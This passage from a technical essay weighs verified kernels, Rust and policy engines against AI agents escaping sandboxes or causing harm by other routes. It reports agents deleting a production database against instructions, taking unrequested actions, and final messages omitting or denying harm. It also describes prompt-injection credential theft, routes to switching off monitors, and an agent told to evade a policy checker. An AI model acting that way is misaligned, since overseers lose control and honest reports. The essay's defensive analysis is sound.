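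*e*^(−*t*/λ)

A company can therefore get much of the benefit by writing only its new code in Rust. However, the decay covers only flaws that people found with the methods of the time. Old code still contains flaws, as Mythos Preview showed by finding some in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and an AI agent can search all of that code.

Google reports that developers have found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. For C and C++, Vander Stoep gives a historical figure of about 1,000 per million lines. Although the Rust figure rests on a single case, chance alone can't explain the gap. The usual 95% confidence interval for one observed event extends to about 5.6 events, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still only about 1/900 of the rate for C and C++.

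The two bodies of code differ in more than their language, though.

| Difference | Probable effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Rust code is newer, and new code tends to have more flaws | Makes Rust look worse than it is |
| People have had less time to find flaws in it | Makes Rust look better |
| The C and C++ figure is historical, and testing tools have improved | Makes Rust look better |
| The Rust code may do different jobs from the C and C++ code | Unknown |

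These differences could hardly account for a factor of 1,000, but they make the exact factor unreliable. The figure also counts only memory-safety errors, so it excludes bugs in which Rust code grants access to the wrong page.

Unsafe blocks seem to cause less trouble in Android than their reputation suggests. Android has 5 million lines of Rust, about 200,000 of them unsafe. If those unsafe lines had as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200. Developers have found one, a buffer overflow in the image-reading library CrabbyAVIF, which Google fixed before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that no program may access.

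Linux offers less evidence because it has too little Rust code to support a reliable vulnerability rate. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* puts the total at over 90,000 lines, about 0.2% of the kernel, and some of that code handles data from untrusted programs and devices. In December 2025 the kernel's maintainers published the first vulnerability record for this code, CVE-2025-68260. The flaw was a race condition in Binder, the driver that Android programs use to communicate, and it could crash the system. As one would expect, it involved an unsafe operation.

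Rust is also cheap to adopt for new code. In Android, medium and large changes are rolled back about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and Rust changes take about 25% less time in review. Many of the engineers write both languages, so differences in skill probably don't explain much of this. seL4's proof cost $362 a line, whereas Google appears to save money on each line of new Rust. Rewriting existing code in Rust would still be expensive.

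### A flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a memory corruption flaw in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw, in an unsafe operation, let a malicious guest write outside the intended area of memory in the monitor's process on the host. They wrote that an attacker could easily use it to crash the host and could conceivably use it as part of a longer attack, but the model did not produce a working exploit. They withheld the project's name because the flaw was still unpatched, and Anthropic's post still omitted the name in July.

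The project was probably Firecracker, a Rust monitor that AWS develops for running different customers' programs on shared machines. On the day the post appeared, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a fix for an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker and credited Anthropic with reporting it. The flaw also fits the post's description. Anthropic's public list of disclosed flaws includes it, rated high, but does not connect it to the April post.

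The Firecracker flaw also shows why reviewing only the unsafe blocks is not enough. According to AWS, a guest could change certain settings of a virtual device after the monitor had activated it. An unsafe operation may be correct for the settings the monitor first checked, then become dangerous when other code lets them change. The flaw affected only users who had switched on an optional feature, and AWS said none of its own services were vulnerable. Running code on the host, rather than crashing the monitor, required further conditions.

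Software around a memory-safe monitor can fail without any memory error. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* describes a flaw in the jailer, a companion program that confines Firecracker. The flaw could let files on the host be overwritten through a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file. Anthropic's list has a similar entry for runc, a widely used program for starting containers, written in the memory-safe language Go. A malicious container image could make runc write to the host's file system. Both flaws let a program write to the wrong file, which the memory safety of Rust and Go does not prevent.

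### Light proofs on Rust code

Some researchers combine the two approaches, letting the compiler deal with memory errors and proving only what it cannot check. The most worrying result so far concerns Tock, an operating system for small embedded chips. Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tock* how the system grew from a research project to securing 10 million computers. Its kernel is written in Rust, and its designers made isolation between programs a main goal. The chips have no page tables. Instead, a simpler unit in the processor holds a list of memory regions and permissions, which the kernel changes when it switches programs.

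*TickTock* reports an attempt to verify that isolation with Flux, a tool that checks annotated Rust code with an automatic solver. The researchers found several subtle bugs that broke isolation, many of which would have let a malicious application take over the whole system. They then redesigned the kernel to rule out such bugs and verified the new version's isolation on most of the chips Tock supports. Before the redesign, *N* was well above zero for Tock, even though it was a production kernel written in a memory-safe language by people who cared about security.

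The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory so that even the hypervisor can't read it. Such a machine can't trust the hypervisor for security services, so a small module inside the machine provides them. *VeriSMo*, from Microsoft Research, presents such a module written in Rust. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) proved the module's functional correctness, along with the confidentiality and integrity of the virtual machine. They show why Rust is not enough with an example similar to the wrong-page one. If a program marks one of its pages as unencrypted and then writes a secret to it, the hypervisor can read the secret even though every step is memory-safe.

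The proofs also use Rust's ownership rules to control access to hardware. To access hardware such as a page of memory, a function must hold a variable that represents permission to do so. This variable exists only during verification and is absent from the compiled program. Because a Rust value has only one owner, two pieces of code can't both hold permission to change the same page. The statement *a* ↦ *v* had the same role in the proof of xv6, but there the proof had to keep track of it, whereas in VeriSMo the Rust compiler's ordinary ownership check tracks the permission.

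While verifying the module, Zhou and colleagues found a subtle confidentiality requirement that AMD had overlooked in its own equivalent module, also written in Rust. VeriSMo performs about as well as a version in C, and a 32-core machine checks the whole proof in about six minutes. However, VeriSMo guards a virtual machine against its host, which is less useful for an AI sandbox because a company confining an agent mostly needs to guard the host against the virtual machine.

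Atmosphere, a complete small kernel, is closer to what a sandbox needs. In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) verified 6,000 lines of Rust with Verus, which VeriSMo also uses. The proof took 1.5 person-years, and the unverified parts of the system took another. That is 0.25 person-years of proof per thousand lines, half the figure for SeKVM and about a fifth of seL4's. There are 3.3 lines of proof for each line of code, not counting the solver's work. A laptop can check the whole proof in under 20 seconds, so a developer can rerun it after every edit.

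Other groups have started from code not written with proof in mind. Gordon (2025) applied Verus to an existing root of trust, the first code that a secure device relies on, and Runtime Verification is proving theorems about Linux's Rust code without changing it. The HyperEnclave team verified only the functions that mattered most for isolation and assumed the others were correct. Such a partial proof is worth more in Rust than it was for Microsoft's Hyper-V, because in Rust only unsafe code can corrupt the data that the proved functions rely on. Google engineers are therefore building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers or AI agents prove that individual unsafe blocks are sound.

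Memory-safe code can still have concurrency bugs. For example, Rust's rules don't prevent deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever. *Converos* describes checking 12 modules of Rust kernel code against short models of how their threads should interact. Four person-months of work uncovered 20 bugs, including deadlocks.

### If one bug is enough

Having fewer bugs may not help much if an agent needs only one to escape. If a sandbox has 20 exploitable bugs and a rewrite in Rust removes the 70% that are memory errors, six remain, and the strong attacker in the earlier formula still breaks out 98% of the time.

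But an attacker often needs more than one bug. Carlini and colleagues explain that a single flaw in Linux usually allows only one forbidden action, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it, and that Mythos Preview had to combine several flaws to gain control. Vander Stoep writes that a high density of flaws undermines good defences because attackers can chain the flaws. Suppose an escape needs one bug of each of two kinds. With 20 of each, the strong attacker almost certainly finds one of each kind. With only one of each, its chance is 25%, and if either kind is absent, the chain fails however good the attacker is.

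A thousandfold cut could also leave a small program with no memory errors. At the C and C++ density, a monitor of 100,000 lines would have about 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities. At Android's Rust density it would have 0.02 on average, giving it a 98% chance of having none. That is probably too optimistic, since a monitor handles raw memory far more than most of Android does. At fifty times that density, the chance of having none would be 37%. Both percentages are guesses about an average program, whereas a proof applies to the particular program someone will run. They also exclude errors like the one in `map_page`.

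Fewer bugs also make each one more expensive to find. Mythos Preview's runs against OpenBSD cost roughly $500 per finding. If findings became a thousand times rarer, each would cost about $500,000. A government could easily pay that, but an agent in a sandbox would have to get that much computing without anyone noticing. Once it had the bugs, turning them into an exploit would be cheap. Mythos Preview built one Linux exploit from already public flaws in less than a day for under $2,000.

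Failed attempts can reveal an attacker. In Android's near-miss, the guard pages turned silent corruption into a crash, as Rust's checks do when a program goes past the end of an array. But the crash report did not make clear that an overflow had caused the crash, which slowed Google's engineers down. An agent could also avoid most failures by reading the monitor's public source code and practising on a copy inside its own sandbox, so the first crash on the real host might come very late or not at all.

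## Whether kernel escape is the route that matters for AI agents

An agent doesn't need an exploit to do harm if someone has already given it enough access. Many agents hold passwords, network connections and permission to change important data, and a kernel proof doesn't restrict how they use them.

### Seven routes to unauthorised harm

| Route | Example | Does a verified kernel block it? |
|---|---|---|
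| Misuse of permissions | The agent deletes a database that it is allowed to change | No, because the policy permits the action |
| Stolen or over-broad credentials | The agent finds a password in a file and signs in elsewhere | Mostly no. The kernel can keep a file out of reach, but an outside service accepts the password from anyone |
| Hostile instructions in data | A web page tells the agent to send out private files | No, though it limits which files the agent can reach |
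| Flaws in tools and services | The agent breaks into a server that it is allowed to contact | No, though a flawed tool on the same machine gives the agent only what that tool could reach |
| Errors in the management layer | The program that creates sandboxes attaches the wrong disk | No, because the kernel enforces whatever policy it receives |
| Persuasion of people | The agent talks an administrator into granting access | No |
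| Kernel escape | The agent exploits a flaw in the kernel and controls the machine | Yes, for the code and properties proved, if the assumptions hold |

The theorems about the kernel cover memory, registers and capabilities on one machine, but much of the harm in the table happens on other machines or in people's decisions. Even on the same machine, an attacker who has taken over the program that stores customer records can steal the records without exploiting the kernel.

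### A coding agent with a repository token

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a perfectly verified kernel, with hardware that meets every assumption of the proof. The agent has a memory buffer for its files and can send messages to a gateway. The gateway is also verified and forwards requests only to the service that hosts the company's code. The agent's task is to fix a small bug, but it holds a repository token, which works like a password for that service and lets it read and change the company's repositories and publish new releases.

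One file in a private repository contains the password to a customer database. While sharing its test results, the agent copies this file into a public repository on the same service, and anyone can now read the password. None of the theorems has failed:

- **Functional correctness.** Every system call did what the specification requires.
- **Integrity.** The agent changed its own buffer and sent messages to the gateway, and the policy authorises both.
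- **Confidentiality.** The policy lets information flow from the agent to the gateway and on to the network, so the theorem doesn't forbid this flow.

The integrity theorem covers only objects in the kernel's state, and the public repository is on another company's computer.

The agent could alter a release just as easily. Suppose the product contains the earlier copying function, with its one-line length check. The agent fixes the bug it was assigned, deletes the check and publishes a new version. Every customer who installs the update then has a buffer overflow. The kernel handles the release as a series of permitted messages, as it would if the agent had left the check in place.

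The company could take away the agent's right to contact the gateway, but then the agent couldn't deliver its work. The company would do better to issue a token that covers one repository and can't publish releases, and to have a person review each change. The hosting service, not the kernel, would enforce those limits.

Something close to the first half of this example has happened. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes a scenario with an attacker, in which a developer asks an agent to summarise bug reports and one report contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them out through an ordinary web request. Nobody notices for days, because the logs contain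 only normal-looking tool calls.

### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues collected 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. In 72 of them, the harm happened in real use. Most of the rest were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products.

Of the 72 real cases, 62 involved no attacker. Misuse of permissions was by far the most common route. Agents acted on the wrong target in 23 of the 72 cases, took a drastic step that required no confirmation in 21, went beyond their task in 10, and broke an explicit rule in 7.

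The best-known example is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database after the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline as a project whose tests recreated a table in the live database, so an agent that ran them to check its bug fix would erase 1,206 records. Current models erased the records in about half of the runs. They erased nothing in 15 runs of a control version whose only difference was that the tests used a temporary database. Letting the tests use the live database was arguably an error in the management layer, and a kernel would have faithfully enforced that arrangement.

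The researchers built 108 such replications. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of runs without the hazard. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explained only 2%. Harm depended far more on what people had put within the agent's reach and what they had asked it to do than on which of these models they used.

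Credentials made some of these mistakes possible. Wang and colleagues include the case of an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government health portals. Australian authorities began investigating the case in September 2026. In the replication, agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. A separate survey found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025.

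Prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in data, caused 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 cases of real harm. Researchers evidently study it far more often than it causes reported damage. Attackers can still use it to misuse permitted access. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that it can make an assistant leak data through channels the assistant is authorised to use.

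Agents find malicious tools harder to resist because users ask for them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that an email package for agents had 15 clean releases before its author added code that sent out copies of messages. In the replications, one model ran a malicious installer in all three attempts.

Agents also do things that nobody asked for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a measurement in which an agent took extra, individually authorised actions in 0% to 17.1% of cases, depending only on the wording of the prompt.

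The catalogue of incidents lists nine causes, and none of them is an agent persuading a person. But people often rely on an agent's account of what it did, and in 77 of 136 harmful runs, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm. A person who approved the next step based on such a message would be misled without any skilful persuasion.

According to OpenAI, agents in its July 2026 security evaluations exploited a known kernel flaw, but the agents that reached the internet did so through a flawed package service they were allowed to use.

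### Why the record favours easy routes

These incidents are good evidence about accidents but much weaker evidence about an agent determined to escape. In most of them, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. An agent with a saved login has no reason to search for a kernel flaw, so easy routes may account for most recorded incidents simply because they are open.

Wang and colleagues' catalogue also makes kernel escapes hard to count. Its cause categories describe why an agent acted and don't include software flaws. Any escapes that did real harm are probably among the 10 cases labelled containment breaches, which would make them at most 14% of the 72 cases. The catalogue excludes incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure. It depends on public reports, so it can't include escapes that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet. News reports can also wrongly blame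 an agent. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

Models that can build kernel exploits are also recent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one such model, more than a year after the catalogue's starting date. The absence of kernel escapes in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what newer agents would do if the easier routes were closed.

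### Why kernel isolation still matters

Coding agents constantly install and run software that neither they nor their users have read. *aiAuthZ* reports that people downloaded compromised versions of LiteLLM, a popular AI library, about 47,000 times in the three hours before the malicious code was removed. On a shared machine, such code could attack other customers even if the agent that installed it behaved well. This risk is the usual reason for isolating programs, and agents make isolation more urgent because they run so much new code.

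Higher-level limits also depend on the kernel. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) present lessons from the company's year of running an agent that manages cloud systems. They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing. They keep human approval for irreversible actions, but if people had to approve every meaningful action, they would still be operating the system "one click at a time". Wang and colleagues measured a similar drawback. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm, but one finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence.

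Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software around it because an agent can bypass any control it can reach. Isolation determines which controls those are. An agent that takes over the kernel can switch off a monitor running on that kernel, or read credentials that a gateway was keeping from the agent.

Closing the easier routes also makes the kernel a more likely target. Let *p* be the chance that an agent does harm by any other route and *k* its chance of doing so through the kernel. If the two are independent, then:

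P(harm) = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)

| Situation | *p* | *k* | Ordinary kernel | Perfect kernel (*k* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy routes open | 30% | 2% | 31% | 30% |
| Easy routes nearly closed | 1% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Nearly closed, and the agent concentrates on the kernel | 1% | 20% | 21% | 1% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a verified kernel can be nearly worthless in one system and essential in another. A company whose agents hold access tokens with broad permissions should narrow those permissions first, while a laboratory that has already removed its agents' network access and credentials has much more to gain from a better kernel.

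In an abstract published by the seL4 Foundation, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the company Kry10 says the goal of security is to make an attack so costly that adversaries go elsewhere. This works less well against an agent confined to one sandbox, because the agent may just try another route out of it.

### Proving the rules above the kernel

In November 2026, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues presented *Tether*, a policy engine that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead and has machine-checked proofs about its rules. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds back its network requests. It translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards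 everything.

Tether also remembers where data came from. Each file has a label, and the confidentiality labels have an order:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

When the agent reads a file, the agent's label rises to at least the file's label. When it copies a file, the copy gets the original's label, as do any further copies. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, then copies a sensitive inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report file now has the inventory's Sensitive label. A simple list of permitted commands would treat the two uploads alike.

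Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved seven invariants about it in Lean. Two of these are that Secret data never enters the agent's context (the text it can see) and that Secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs cover every starting state and abstract action sequences of any length. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

In the repository-token example, Tether would stop the agent from publishing the database password, provided someone had labelled the file containing it Secret. If the password were in an ordinary source file, Tether would treat it like the rest of the source code. Its network rules apply to whole hosts, so they don't distinguish a private repository from a public one on the same service. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that no such monitor can stop an agent from maliciously changing code in a file it is allowed to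 edit, so the altered release would go through.

Tether's translation from system calls to abstract actions has not been proved correct. If it misses a copy, the proved rules work from a false record. The researchers tested the translation with random sequences of file operations and with an AI agent told to evade it. The tests exposed gaps, and over three versions the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

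On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's own reviewer, a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. Tether's perfect score covers only actions it can model, which excludes background processes and database queries. The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark recordings, so it may do worse on new tasks. By their count, 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other needed a person or another model to judge the content.

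Tether relies on the Linux kernel being secure, and Sistla and colleagues put kernel exploits outside its scope. Its proved rules therefore depend on an unproved kernel. The seL4 kernel is proved, but it has no rules about repositories.

### Checking permissions before the agent starts

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs agents in sandboxes, and a supervisor outside each sandbox checks network requests. The supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps the real credentials and adds them only to requests that pass its checks. In the repository-token example, the agent would never hold the token, so it couldn't leak it, but it could still misuse any request the rules allowed.

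OpenShell's policy prover works on the rules, not on the agent's behaviour. An operator sets a boundary, and the prover checks that

permitted actions ⊆ actions inside the boundary

If the rules permit an action outside the boundary, the prover gives a concrete example. Suppose the boundary excludes publishing releases, but a new rule permits any write to the company's repositories. If the model of permissions includes releases, the prover should report that the rule permits publishing one. This could catch an error in the management layer before it causes harm.

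The prover covers only the permissions in its model, and Sistla and colleagues note that it checks actions one at a time. It would treat both uploads of the report the same way, even after the inventory had replaced the report's contents. Dogwood, a policy system from AWS, takes earlier tool calls into account, but it does not label files and can track data through only a limited number of copies.

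A blocked agent can also propose a change to its own policy, and NVIDIA leaves the final approval to a person. This is a sensible way to handle rules that are too strict, but it gives the agent regular opportunities to persuade the reviewer. The prover helps because the reviewer can see what the new rule would permit, as well as the agent's reasons for wanting it.

### Requiring a proof with the agent's work

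Another approach is to accept an agent's output only if it comes with a proof. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook, of AWS, describes theorem provers and language models as complementary, because the provers supply correctness and the models make the provers easier to use.

If the company required a proof that the copying function met its specification, the agent could not delete the length check and still publish the release, because the proof would fail without the check. But the agent could still put a flaw in a function with no specification, or in the script that builds the product. The company would also have to keep the specification and the checker where the agent couldn't change them.

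| | What people prove | Stops the agent publishing the password? | Stops the altered release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified kernel | The agent gets only the access that the kernel's policy allows | No | No |
| Tether | Its policy keeps seven invariants over any sequence of modelled actions | Yes, if the file has the right label | No |
| OpenShell's prover | Modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary | Only if the boundary excludes public repositories | Only if the boundary excludes publishing releases |
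| Proof-checked output | The submitted code meets its specification | No | Yes, if the change breaks a proved property |

A company could combine these defences, but the separate proofs would not automatically cover the combined system. At the seL4 summit in 2026, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta warned that a system can be unpredictable even when each component behaves as proved. Tether, for example, relies on Linux features, so a company would have to run it in a Linux virtual machine on a verified hypervisor. An agent that took over that Linux kernel could switch Tether off. The hypervisor would still protect the other virtual machines, but the network rules would remain in force only if the company had put the program that enforces them, along with the repository token, in a separate virtual machine.
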